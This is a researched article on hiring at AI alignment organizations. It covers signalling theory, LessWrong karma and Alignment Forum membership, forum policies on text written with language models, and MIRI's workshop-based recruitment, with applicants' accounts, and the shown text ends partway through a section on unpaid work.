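# Forum writing, degrees and work trials in hiring at AI alignment organizations

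## Why alignment employers looked for substitutes for degrees

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. It became a paid occupation before it became an academic subject. In 2010, and even in 2020, employers hiring alignment researchers had to judge research ability in a field with almost no degree programmes, few senior people who could vouch for a newcomer, and no agreement on methods.

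Universities were slow to offer a credential in alignment. A few research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2016, let doctoral students write on alignment, but those students took their degrees in computer science or a related subject. Taught courses came later. The organizers of the *AI evaluation programme*, an academic course on measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems, present it as a foundation for "the first MSc in the field". That is promotional copy, and evaluation is only one branch of the subject, but such a claim is plausible only in a field with few established degrees.

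### The employers and the two forums

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2000, is the oldest of the specialist employers. Its researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of idealized reasoning agents until 2024, when the institute turned to policy and public advocacy. Redwood Research, another Berkeley non-profit, began in 2021 and had ten staff that October. It runs experiments on machine-learning models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are companies that build the most capable AI models, so people in the field call them frontier laboratories. Each employs safety researchers within a much larger business.

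Much early alignment writing appeared on LessWrong, a public forum that opened in 2009 and lets anyone register. In 2018 the LessWrong team launched a second site, the Alignment Forum, with about 50 to 100 members from the research organizations and their collaborators. Its developers said that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal. They also wanted newcomers to be able to prove themselves, and directed them to do so on LessWrong, where all of the Alignment Forum's content also appears. The developers expected the site to serve some of the functions that journals and referees serve elsewhere.

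Alignment researchers disagreed widely over methods. In one of the first series on the new forum, two MIRI researchers set out mathematical puzzles about an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Three years later, Redwood's staff were training a language model never to continue a story in a way that injured a character. A person could be excellent at either kind of work and of little use at the other, and employers could not tell from a strong publication record in ordinary machine learning whether a candidate could choose a problem that mattered for alignment.

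### A small field with few referees

In October 2021 Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, estimated that about 100 people worked on alignment out of concern for existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). He placed about 30 of them in alignment organizations, 30 in industry laboratories, 30 in universities, 10 in independent work and none in government. These numbers were very rough because he had rounded the total to the nearest power of ten and the parts to the nearest half power, so a "30" could mean anything between about 18 and 56.

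The most detailed later count of organizations, from September 2025, estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It is hard to compare with Thomas's number because Thomas counted people by their motive, while the 2025 count took every organization with a visible safety focus and estimated its staff, largely from its website. The count's technical figures fit growth of about 21% a year, which would imply roughly 290 people in 2021, nearly three times what Thomas reported. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that his group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Outsiders can do little better than guess the numbers at the frontier laboratories. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly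 estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

In a field of 100 people, or even 600, most applicants have never worked with anyone whose opinion the employer trusts. This problem has persisted as the field has grown. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Its interviewees had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, sometimes even when they had the money to hire. They responded by taking only candidates who could work with little supervision. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications.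 Ordinary academic references helped little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS has an interest in this conclusion because its fellowship provides such a period of observation, and its report summarizes impressions from interviews without giving counts. Still, the complaint about references is plausible. A reference is informative when the employer knows how the referee has rated other people, and a professor outside the field has rated nobody the employer knows.

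### What makes something a hiring signal

Economists have a standard account of how employers learn from the things applicants choose to acquire. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer does not know what the worker will produce and may not find out for some time. The employer can see personal characteristics, which Spence divided into "indices" that the applicant cannot alter, such as age, and "signals" that the applicant can acquire at a cost in money, time or mental strain.

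A signal separates able candidates from others only when able people can acquire it more easily. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about acquiring it, and employers would learn nothing from who had it.

In Spence's numerical example, workers in Group I produce 1 unit of value and workers in Group II produce 2. Education of level *y* costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2, and it doesn't change the productivity of either. If the employer believes that anyone with education of at least *y\** produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pays them those amounts, no worker gains by choosing a level other than 0 or *y\**.

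- A Group I worker stays at 0 if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1.
- A Group II worker goes to *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2.

For any threshold between 1 and 2 the groups sort themselves, and the employer's experience confirms the belief that produced the sorting.

Nothing in this process pushes the threshold down to the lowest level that works. A Group II worker spends 0.55 on the signal at *y\** = 1.1 and 0.95 at *y\** = 1.9, but the employer learns the same thing either way. Signalling can also leave both groups worse off. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average product, which is 1.75 if a quarter of the workers belong to Group I. With the threshold at 1.1, Group I gets 1 and Group II keeps 1.45 after signalling costs. An employer who suspects that a degree requirement is well above the necessary level therefore has a reason to look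 for a cheaper signal that sorts people equally well.

Two other points in Spence's paper are relevant to a small, new field. First, employers correct mistaken beliefs by hiring people and watching what they do. They get no data about kinds of applicants who never enter the market, so a false belief about them can last indefinitely. A laboratory that interviews only people with doctorates, for example, will not discover how people without them would have done. Second, a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because one kind of ability can make it easier to acquire while another makes no difference.

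### A PhD, a long technical post and a paid trial

A PhD takes about five years, on a stipend well below an engineer's salary. It meets Spence's condition fairly well for academic research, since people with a talent for research find those years less painful and are more likely to finish. An employer spends almost nothing to use the degree as a filter, because the university has already paid for admission, supervision and examination, and the recruiter only has to read one line of a CV. The employer's main loss is the able people the requirement turns away, and that loss is hidden.

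How much a doctorate signals depends on the job. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, someone who could enter one of the ten best machine-learning PhD programmes would be on track to lead research. A strong software engineer could apply immediately to contribute to empirical research, even without a background in machine learning. MATS's interviewees made a similar distinction between research roles at the frontier laboratories and roles there that put safety methods into production systems. The production roles require senior engineering skills. People usually acquire these over years in industry, so a thesis is weak evidence of them, and the laboratories fill many of the roles from their existing staff.

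A long technical post on one of the forums takes the candidate days or weeks, usually unpaid, and requires nobody's permission. Anyone can easily publish something, so a post distinguishes a candidate only if informed readers judge it both new and correct, which most people could not achieve in any amount of time. Judging this takes the employer more effort, since someone competent has to read the post. Votes and comments from other readers reduce that effort, which partly explains why karma, the score that a post or user gets from votes, looked attractive as a shortcut. Language models have probably made the shortcut worse. They have made fluent technical prose easier to produce for able and less able writers alike, so by Spence's condition fluency should lose its value as a signal, leaving the employer to check the argument itself.

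Forum writing also lets candidates build a reputation for honest reporting. Spence's model deliberately leaves this out because his applicants enter the market too rarely to build one. A regular forum author writes under one name for years, for readers who remember earlier mistakes and can see how the author answers criticism. A forum portfolio, the posts and comments a candidate can show, is therefore closer to a track record than a single certificate is. But it favours people who had the spare time to build a portfolio.

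In a paid trial, the candidate does real work with the team for days or months before the employer decides. The pay covers much of the financial cost, but a person with a job may have to take leave or resign, and a person with small children may be unable to travel. These obstacles have little to do with ability, so the employer learns little from a candidate's willingness to do a trial and has to judge the work itself. Economists call this screening, in which the employer sets a test and observes the outcome, whereas in signalling the candidate moves first. According to Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, most such models start from a labour market where differences in ability are not evident at hiring "or even soon thereafter", so jobs are allocated using imperfect indicators. A trial lets the employer discover some of these differences before committing to hire.

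A work trial demands more of the employer than the other methods do, because it requires both wages and the attention of senior staff, which alignment organizations lack. Some of MATS's interviewees wanted four-week trials purely for assessment, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Organizations also complained that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Both views can be right if they concern different qualities. A month may be enough to see whether someone writes sound code and works well with the team, but far too short to see whether that person picks good problems.

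### Finding, interviewing and hiring

An employer can use a signal to find a candidate, to decide whether to grant an interview, or to decide whether to make an offer. A signal can be strong for one of these uses and worthless for another.

An employer looking for people who have not applied needs a signal that is already public. The signal can be noisy, because a mistake at this stage leads only to an unanswered email. Forum posts are well suited to this, unlike paid trials, which cannot be used to find people. Employers had this need in 2021, when Thomas guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed. Presumably few of them had held an alignment job they could put on a CV.

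According to *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, most technology companies that work on AI safety probably receive more than 100 applications for each position, and even a candidate among the best five is more likely to get a rejection than an offer. At ten minutes each, 100 applications take two working days to read. That pace leaves no time to study a long argument about agent theory, so recruiters rely more on what they can read in seconds, such as a degree, a former employer, or perhaps the title of a post they already know.

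By the time an employer makes an offer, only a few candidates remain and a mistake is expensive. The same essay estimates that the employer has a CV and between 3 and 10 hours of interviews to go on at this point. Reading a candidate's best posts closely, setting a task or paying for a trial can all be worth the money here, because each adds a good deal to the little the employer knows.

Statements about hiring often blur these uses. If a researcher says an employer discovered her through LessWrong, that is evidence of how the employer finds candidates, but the offer may have rested entirely on a trial. Similarly, waiving a degree requirement shows only who may apply. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) listed routes into the field for people outside the usual academic and laboratory pipelines, and noted that most of these programmes explicitly do not require a PhD or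 earlier machine-learning publications. That does not show how many of the people they accept have either.

Predictive validity measures how well a hiring signal works. It is the correlation between a measure taken at selection and later performance in the job. A small organization can hardly estimate it from its own staff, because with ten hires, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.8.

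## What LessWrong karma and Alignment Forum membership measure

Some applicants to alignment organizations have a LessWrong karma score or belong to the Alignment Forum. What an employer can infer from either depends on who grants it and why. The LessWrong team publishes most of the rules for granting them, and its moderators have explained much of the rest in comment threads.

### How a post gets its score

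LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. Users can click once for a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong vote. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength* reference page, last edited in April 2024, a normal vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote counts for 1 point from a newcomer, 3 from someone with 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and 13 at 100,000, up to a maximum of 16 at 500,000.

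Suppose 100 people read a technical post on agent theory and 20 upvote it, 16 with normal votes and 4 with strong ones. A second post, about a question everyone has a view on, gets 1,000 readers, and 80 upvote it with the same mix of normal and strong votes.

| Post | Upvotes | Karma of each voter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 20 of 100 readers | 100 to 249 | 16 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 28 |
| Technical | 20 of 100 readers | 5,000 to 9,999 | 16 × 2 + 4 × 8 = 64 |
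| Popular | 80 of 1,000 readers | 100 to 249 | 64 × 1 + 16 × 3 = 112 |

The technical post's score more than doubles when the same number of better-established users vote for it. When both posts have the same kind of voter, the popular post scores four times as high as the technical one, although only 8% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 20% of the technical post's readers.

A score also doesn't show how much voters disagreed. If all votes had equal weight, 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes would give 20 points, the same as 20 upvotes and no downvotes. A user's own karma accumulates over everything they have written, so hundreds of comments with modest scores can earn as much as a few posts with very high scores.

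A LessWrong moderator has defended the weighting as perhaps the most helpful change the team has made to the site. The moderator argued that on most of the internet, whoever turns up when something becomes popular decides its score, and that weighting gives regular users some protection from this. Other users objected that strong votes reward people who use them without restraint. Several users with heavy votes replied that they had used strong votes less as their voting weight grew, because a 10-point vote can swamp everyone else's opinion of a comment.

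At one time Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong, had a strong vote worth 13 points. Where he had used it, a high score partly reflected his opinion, so MIRI could learn less from the score than an outside employer could.

Alignment Forum karma is a separate score, and only members' votes add to it. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021, LessWrong shows a main score that combines karma from both sites and a secondary score for the Alignment Forum, while the Alignment Forum shows only its own. A post's two scores can be quite different. The Alignment Forum score is the better guide to what specialists thought because a large general audience cannot inflate it, but so few people can vote that three or four strong votes may make up most of a score.

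### What voters reward

LessWrong tells voters that an upvote means "I want to see more of this". Readers may want more of something because it contains a new and correct result, but also because it is clear, topical or funny, or because they already agreed with it.

Karma also depends on visibility, because a post that collects votes early stays in view and collects more. The staff of the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, worried that this favoured posts about the community and other subjects on which anyone could comment. For example, they thought a post complaining about the site's font might get more engagement than a harder and more important one about how to improve fact-checking. One user there thought high karma was still a good sign of quality but low karma meant little, because good specialist posts often went unread. If that holds on LessWrong, an employer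 can use high karma to find candidates but shouldn't reject anyone for low karma.

Voters also look at a post's existing score before they vote, and some try to move it towards the number they think the post deserves. A moderator has defended this practice, arguing that it separates good posts from great ones better than if everyone upvoted both. However, it makes the votes on a post less than fully independent opinions.

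Familiarity with the site's own literature probably helps an author. One moderator preferred to read interpretability research (work on what happens inside a model as it produces an output) by people who had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, or had learned the same skills elsewhere. Another user, explaining a hostile vote on a post about model distillation, said that its author had not read the basic arguments about AI risk. Both may have been right about the work they were judging, but a capable machine-learning researcher from outside the site can lose votes at first for gaps that a few weeks of reading would fill.

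Good prose also helps a post earn karma. A contributor who had mostly stopped taking part thought readers expected the polish of Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander, which made posting take a lot of effort. The contributor also did not want votes to pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average. Employers cannot see the work of people who stay away for such reasons.

The Alignment Forum's early users were more specialized. During the site's trial period, its developers asked 34 of them to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research of the kind done at MIRI averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, explanations and summaries of earlier alignment work 3.7, and routine forecasting of advanced AI 2.2. With so few respondents, the gap between theory and machine learning is too small to mean much, but the respondents clearly preferred original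 research to forecasting.

The Alignment Forum FAQ describes votes as a distributed rating of quality and compares them to peer review, but voters, unlike referees, don't have to read the paper or give reasons. In *Review AI Alignment posts...*, an appeal to LessWrong's users, a member of the site's team reported that many people, including Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, had asked for more review. The team had hesitated to set up anything official, partly because a field without agreed methods has trouble agreeing on standards of quality. More recently, the founders of a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research appealed for authors, reviewers and editors in *An Alignment Journal*.

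### How people become Alignment Forum members

Members can post and comment on the Alignment Forum without review, and they can promote other people's work from LessWrong. This power to promote is the main reason for caution over admissions. A moderator compared members to curators and noted that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum are not members. According to the FAQ, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by 2021, but there were only about 50 to 100 members. Alignment Forum posts listed on a CV therefore don't imply membership.

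The Alignment Forum sets the bar for membership above professional alignment work, "even if you are doing really great work". Its recommended route has four steps:

1. The candidate writes about alignment on LessWrong and joins discussions there.
2. A member or an administrator promotes some of this work to the Alignment Forum.
3. This happens repeatedly, until several members are keen to see what the candidate writes.
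4. The administrators, who watch both sites, may then offer membership.

Alignment Forum members were a sizable share of the field in 2021. Thomas estimated that the whole field had about 100 people, which, allowing for his rounding, could mean anywhere from about 30 to 300, so members may have made up most of the field or only a sixth of it. They make up a much smaller share of a field of about 600 technical staff, if membership has grown as slowly as promised in the FAQ.

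The moderators also admitted members by less formal routes. One moderator described these in a reply to someone who had just been admitted and did not know why. Nobody had been paying much attention to promoting posts or adding members, so shortly before a blog-writing day at MIRI's summer fellows programme, the moderator went through old applications and approved three or four people. A person could expect to get in by writing good comments that members promoted, by having a name that the moderator recognized for good alignment work, or by coming to an event whose attendees the team thought should be members. The moderator planned to start reading applicants' comments and asking "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to say what made a comment good.

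Two of these routes depend on whom the moderators already knew or had met. The timing suggests that the moderators admitted people because MIRI had chosen them for its summer programme. If so, MIRI learned nothing new from their membership.

Promotion is uneven too. A moderator estimated that a few members did almost all of it, and one member had never promoted anyone else's post. An employer who reads only the Alignment Forum profile of a contributor without full membership sees a selection of posts that other people made. One such contributor complained that the selection seemed haphazard and worried that visitors to the profile would misjudge their work.

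### Peter Hase's applications

In 2020 Peter Hase was a PhD student working on interpretability. He applied for Alignment Forum membership twice that year through the website, giving more detail about his research the second time, and heard nothing. He was also writing a long review of the interpretability literature with Owen Shen, who was already a member. In December Shen approached a moderator, who suggested that they post the review on LessWrong and let the team promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could publish it from his own account. Hase applied a third time, explaining the collaboration, and again got no reply.

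The week before the review came out in April 2021, Shen asked again, and Hase learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. The review named him as co-author, but a software bug kept him from answering comments on it at the Alignment Forum. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed anything. The moderator said it had not, then that nobody was responsible for admitting members, and finally that the team was too busy to look into it for a few weeks.

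Hase made the dispute public in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). He accepted that a forum needs a standard, but complained that this one had no published standard and nobody accountable for applying it, so it had in effect been closed to outsiders for more than six months. He expected this to exclude useful contributors and damage the field's reputation in universities, where candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks. He thought sending academics to LessWrong first made the problem worse, because they would see it as a rationality forum with controversial associations. In the discussion that followed, he warned that the Alignment Forum could look like an "old boys' club" and asked for acceptance rates or examples of records that had been good enough for membership.

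A moderator apologized for the poor communication and defended the policy. The application form only collected information for later rounds of invitations, and the team did not reply to individual applications. The team almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that it considered good. Almost every researcher the team consulted while planning the forum had refused to take part in an open one, and they saw the closed membership as nearly the whole benefit. Anyone could still post on LessWrong and get replies immediately, which the moderator thought was easier than getting a paper into a journal. The moderator compared members to journal editors or conference reviewers, whom other fields also choose opaquely. The team had considered trial memberships but expected people to be angry if they were refused after a trial.

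This is a reasonable answer to the charge that outsiders could not take part, but it is less helpful to someone trying to find out what record would be sufficient. A person who had helped design the forum acknowledged this problem, explaining that the team had set a high standard and left it opaque because it could not say in advance who was suitable. The team had also hoped to make membership matter as little as possible, which this person said was plainly not working.

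Hase then asked whether he met the bar. The moderator replied that the team had decided he did not yet, although the review was "great", and added that he would probably need more papers of direct relevance or excellent references. An employer would get both from an ordinary academic application, so membership awarded for these adds little to a CV.

The moderator also admitted to a possible blind spot. Transparency researchers could publish in computer-science venues more easily than people working on the theory of agents, so the moderators missed much of the transparency work. The moderator had recently come to think transparency research more important, and might later "feel really silly" for having judged Hase below the bar. By this reasoning, missing membership should count least against candidates who had somewhere else to publish.

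The team changed the submission rules within months but kept membership as selective as before. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly to the Alignment Forum and get a decision within three days. Rejections come with at least one sentence of explanation, as Hase had proposed in the discussion. Each submission also appears on LessWrong immediately, whatever the decision.

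Hase continued to publish on interpretability and safety. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which he wrote with three others, found that a popular method of locating where a language model stores a fact was a poor guide to which layer to edit to change it. He also co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. He still commented occasionally on LessWrong. Above his remarks from the 2021 dispute, *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies* lists a comment endorsing a paper's advice to test interpretability techniques on randomly or adversarially chosen tasks.

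The refusal clearly did not mean that he was unable to do alignment research. But the moderators had judged his record as a student at the time, and had not predicted his later work. Measuring how often they turned away people who later did good work would require the records of everyone who applied, including people they refused who then left the field.

### Posts written with language models

An employer reading a recent post also has to judge how much of it the candidate wrote. In 2025 LessWrong barred first-time writers from submitting any text produced by a language model. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided typical AI-assistant style. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. The moderators later conceded that the style rule had amounted to a ban, and that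 they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

LessWrong replaced most of this policy in early 2026. Authors must now put model output in a labelled block that names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and a person's text that a model substantially edited. Light edits and code are exempt. Detection software now rejects unlabelled posts that score above a threshold, even from established users, and the moderators said they would lower that threshold. The EA Forum (2026) took a milder approach in July and began labelling posts automatically based on a detector's score, after finding that authors disclosed both too much and too little.

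LessWrong made the change because readers treat a post as testimony, assuming that the author believes each sentence and could explain it if asked. Employers make the same assumption when they treat a post as a sample of someone's thinking, so the rule should make unlabelled posts somewhat better evidence than they were in 2025. How much better depends on how accurate the detector is. In 2025 a moderator thought that within months the team would no longer be able to recognize model-written submissions. The EA Forum's moderators have since called their detector "remarkably accurate", but neither claim came with error rates.

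The line between light and heavy editing is also hard to draw. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his widely read posts, but the moderators told him the posts were fine and the detector had scored them zero. When he suggested that authors could declare that they stood behind a text, a moderator answered that people, including some users with high karma, were bad at judging this.

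The exemption for research help matters most for hiring. A person may take facts, examples and whole arguments from a model and leave the post unlabelled, provided that the wording is their own. One reader objected that the source of the claims mattered more than the source of the words. An employer has even more reason to think so, because someone who writes well but got the central idea from a model can comply fully with the policy. Posts from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are much less likely to rely on a model's ideas, but a candidate who entered the field recently has no posts that old.

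## What MIRI asked of applicants

In the 2010s MIRI told prospective researchers and engineers that they did not need a doctorate. It preferred to watch them work, at first in workshops and short contracts, and from 2018 also through programming tests. Its staff encouraged forum writing most strongly in 2022, when they were short of new ideas and needed engineers less. Most of this comes from MIRI's own statements and from accounts that two unsuccessful applicants published. These sources are much better evidence of what MIRI asked for than of why it hired the people it did.

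### Workshops and contract work in the mid-2010s

Malo Bourgon, then a program management analyst at MIRI and later its chief executive, described its hiring in an interview in the mid-2010s. MIRI wanted people who were interested in its research problems and had strong talent in mathematics or another quantitative subject. Further academic study helped because it taught people more mathematics, but it was not necessary. The usual route was informal and gradual:

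1. The candidate chose a problem from MIRI's research guide, learned the relevant mathematics and looked for a new angle on it.
2. The candidate could join or start a MIRIx group, a local study or research group whose expenses MIRI paid. MIRI expected to notice people who did well in one.
3. The candidate attended a MIRI workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI regarded this step as essential and paid for everything, including international flights.
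4. If the workshop went well, the candidate might spend part of the week on MIRI's research as a contractor, remotely or on site.
5. If both sides were still interested, MIRI might offer a full-time post.

Candidates could also share their writing on MIRI's research forum, a forerunner of the Alignment Forum. A link to a LessWrong or blog post appeared on the main site once it had two upvotes. This was the closest MIRI came to a rule based on votes, and it only affected what the site's readers saw.

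This route suited an employer that hired very few people. Someone who disliked the mathematics would probably give up in the first weeks, so staff spent time only on those who continued. But candidates had no stated standard to aim for. The interviewer had heard elsewhere that anyone among the best of their year in a quantitative subject at a top university should try, so academic results were still an informal guide to who had a chance.

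### Engineers after 2018

In 2017 MIRI began new lines of research that involved building software to test its theoretical ideas, much of it in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), who had himself come to MIRI through a workshop, explained that it could now also use excellent engineers. Previously, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, whose research taste had to match its own very closely.

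Soares asked for "high-end Google programmer levels of capability". Applicants did not need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. They had to take MIRI's problem seriously, and he warned that many people who came to agree with MIRI had needed months or years to do so.

Engineers could apply directly or talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting. Another route was AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a four-and-a-half-day workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI admitted only people who Shlegeris thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. Soares directed mathematicians instead to a summer programme, which had taken 30 fellows and 6 interns that year.

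Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private. He expected this to make new researchers harder to attract and evaluate, because staff would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with outsiders. It must also have made forum writing less useful to would-be engineers, who could not improve on software they had never seen. Mathematicians could still write about MIRI's published problems, and MIRI could still assess engineers with a programming test.

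In March 2019 MIRI added a note to its research guide, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*, advising people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply for an AIRCS workshop and an engineering job. MIRI told them they didn't need to be familiar with its research already.

### An application in 2019

One applicant that year had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory in France and had programmed only some of the time. He decided to try after Yudkowsky shared a post by Shlegeris urging software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI. He had read Yudkowsky's essays and skimmed some of MIRI's papers.

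He first took a multiple-choice quiz run by Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers, and found it extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. At this stage he admitted that he had read little of MIRI's work and was not convinced that AI was a serious risk. He thought this would end his application, but it continued. In the second call he completed a short programming exercise and answered questions on theory, getting some wrong.

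MIRI then invited him to an AIRCS workshop and gave him a programming project to do in 14 hours over two days. It paid him for the time, at a rate that earned him more in two hours than a French doctoral student earned in a day. He did well. He wondered why MIRI had invited him to California before seeing the result, and Shlegeris later explained that he had thought the applicant was very likely to succeed.

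The workshop began about a month later and lasted five nights. Around 20 people attended, including some who already knew the AI safety literature well and others who came out of curiosity. They spent much of the time on CFAR's techniques and on "circling", a group exercise in which people try to put their feelings into words. For some exercises, each participant had to choose a problem, which could be personal. One of his biggest problems was that he had no salary, and the instructors helping him with it might also have a say in whether MIRI gave him one. He also had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew whether he had the internship he was hoping for.

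A MIRI employee told one candidate to treat the workshop as a chance to socialize, not as a job interview. The candidate told Shlegeris that he found it awkward to combine the two, and suggested that MIRI warn future candidates. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI did not want to go further with him for the moment.

The applicant published his account, and Shlegeris replied in public. He called the applicant smart and a good programmer, and confirmed that the decision was based on the workshop. His best guess before the workshop had been that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately. He said the invitation had been a gamble that the applicant might fit in anyway, but he had not. The applicant answered that he would have liked to know this beforehand. He had thought MIRI might hire developers who got on with its staff and give them time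 to learn the rest.

This reply is hard to reconcile with MIRI's advertising. The note in the research guide was not strictly false, since a person can have thought hard about AI risk without knowing any of MIRI's theorems. But an engineer who read it would reasonably have expected to be judged on engineering. In practice, technical ability was enough to get an invitation, but MIRI required more before making an offer.

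The complaint about the setting is partly about the quality of MIRI's evidence. Shlegeris gave a talk on when advanced AI might arrive and asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. The applicant thought the whole approach was mistaken, but gave only a small part of his objection. He doubted that he could explain the rest easily or that it would help him get hired. MIRI was trying to find out how he thought about AI risk, and he had a reason to hide it. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was awkward, but believed he had warned the applicant. The applicant conceded that he might have forgotten the warning.

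One reader defended the format, arguing that several days of conversation reveal more about how a person thinks than a two-hour interview or a coding project. That is probably true of people who can ignore the job at stake. The same reader thought most participants did this better than the applicant had, though the applicant may have had more at stake than most.

MIRI did not always require the same commitment. Edward Kmett, who was at the same workshop, had been working with MIRI for about 16 months and chose much of his own work, partly because some of his projects needed outside feedback. He had studied MIRI's aims closely and attended eight to ten of the workshops, but he was well known for functional programming in Haskell, not for writing about alignment.

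### Viktoriya's application

Viktoriya, a software engineer in Russia, applied in February 2020 and had a worse experience. She writes in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* that Triplebyte told her she had done particularly well on its quiz, and that Shlegeris rejected her the same day. His rejection included a list of tasks she could do to impress him and get back into the process. Each looked like about a week's work, and she mentions no payment for them.

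In 2020, Viktoriya completed eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In her LessWrong question *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), she reported that Shlegeris had told her she had succeeded. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and promised to contact her when it resumed.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, answered that MIRI had slowed its hiring because of the pandemic, and that some research programmes were reconsidering their direction before taking on more people. MIRI had still made three hires in the previous few months, all for niche positions. By June 2022 Viktoriya had not heard from Shlegeris. She suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers around the time she applied, and that the pandemic was mostly an excuse.

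Poor administration explains some of this. A former MIRI recruiter replied that the institute kept a record of applicants then, but had no system for checking whether anyone had been forgotten. People who fitted no clear category often waited a long time for an answer or never got one. He thought that a rejection with tasks attached was kinder than silence. Such tasks can also be a good test, since a week of proof exercises takes skill and persistence, but only if the employer has a job to offer at the end. MIRI asked Viktoriya for this evidence of ability, which took a week to produce, and then did not use it.

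### New ideas as the scarce resource

MIRI's needs had changed by 2022. It spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, while giving its existing research smaller-scale support. In March 2022 a MIRI staff member listed two kinds of people it wanted. The top priority by far was people who could generate promising new alignment ideas, but they seemed to be rare. MIRI also wanted executives who could run a large alignment project with little supervision, and it invited them to prove themselves on the Visible Thoughts Project, its effort to collect stories annotated with the reasoning behind them. The staff member suggested that everyone else apply to Redwood, which wanted engineers much more than MIRI did.

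MIRI advised people with ideas to post them on LessWrong first, and would consider it "crazy to not fund anyone" whose ideas or ways of thinking offered a shred of hope. The money might come through a job at MIRI or from an outside funder.

This is MIRI's clearest endorsement of forum writing as a route into paid research. A written argument is a direct sample of the ability to have ideas, which a quiz score or a degree is not. MIRI's own researchers would decide whether an idea was hopeful, and they could judge a post with 10 karma as easily as one with 200, provided they came across it.

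No available source shows MIRI using karma or Alignment Forum membership as a hiring criterion. MIRI recommends writing in its statements but doesn't require a karma score or membership, and neither applicant reports being asked about either. A staff member at the AIRCS workshop did suggest that the first applicant read alignment forums and write down any ideas he had, but the applicant had asked how a person could help, not how to get hired.

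Writers could not count on getting MIRI's attention either. A software engineer had posts accepted on the Alignment Forum about a problem MIRI had said it cared about, but waited months for anyone at MIRI to reply and then got one dismissive sentence. An ordinary technology company took less than a month to go from application to offer. This is one person's report, and MIRI may have been right about the idea, but it suggests that acceptance on the forum did not guarantee a careful reading. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* points out that forum posts earn no credibility outside the field, so a writer whom MIRI ignored also had little to show other employers.

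### The dispute over unpaid work

Also in 2022, the LessWrong post *Have You Tried Hiring People?* reproduced an argument about MIRI's recruitment from the comments on Scott Alexander's blog. The critics had read MIRI's advert for research fellows, which still described a route similar to that of the mid-2010s. Applicants had to have attended at least one research workshop, and MIRI also recommended going to several MIRIx meetings and publishing new results on its forums.

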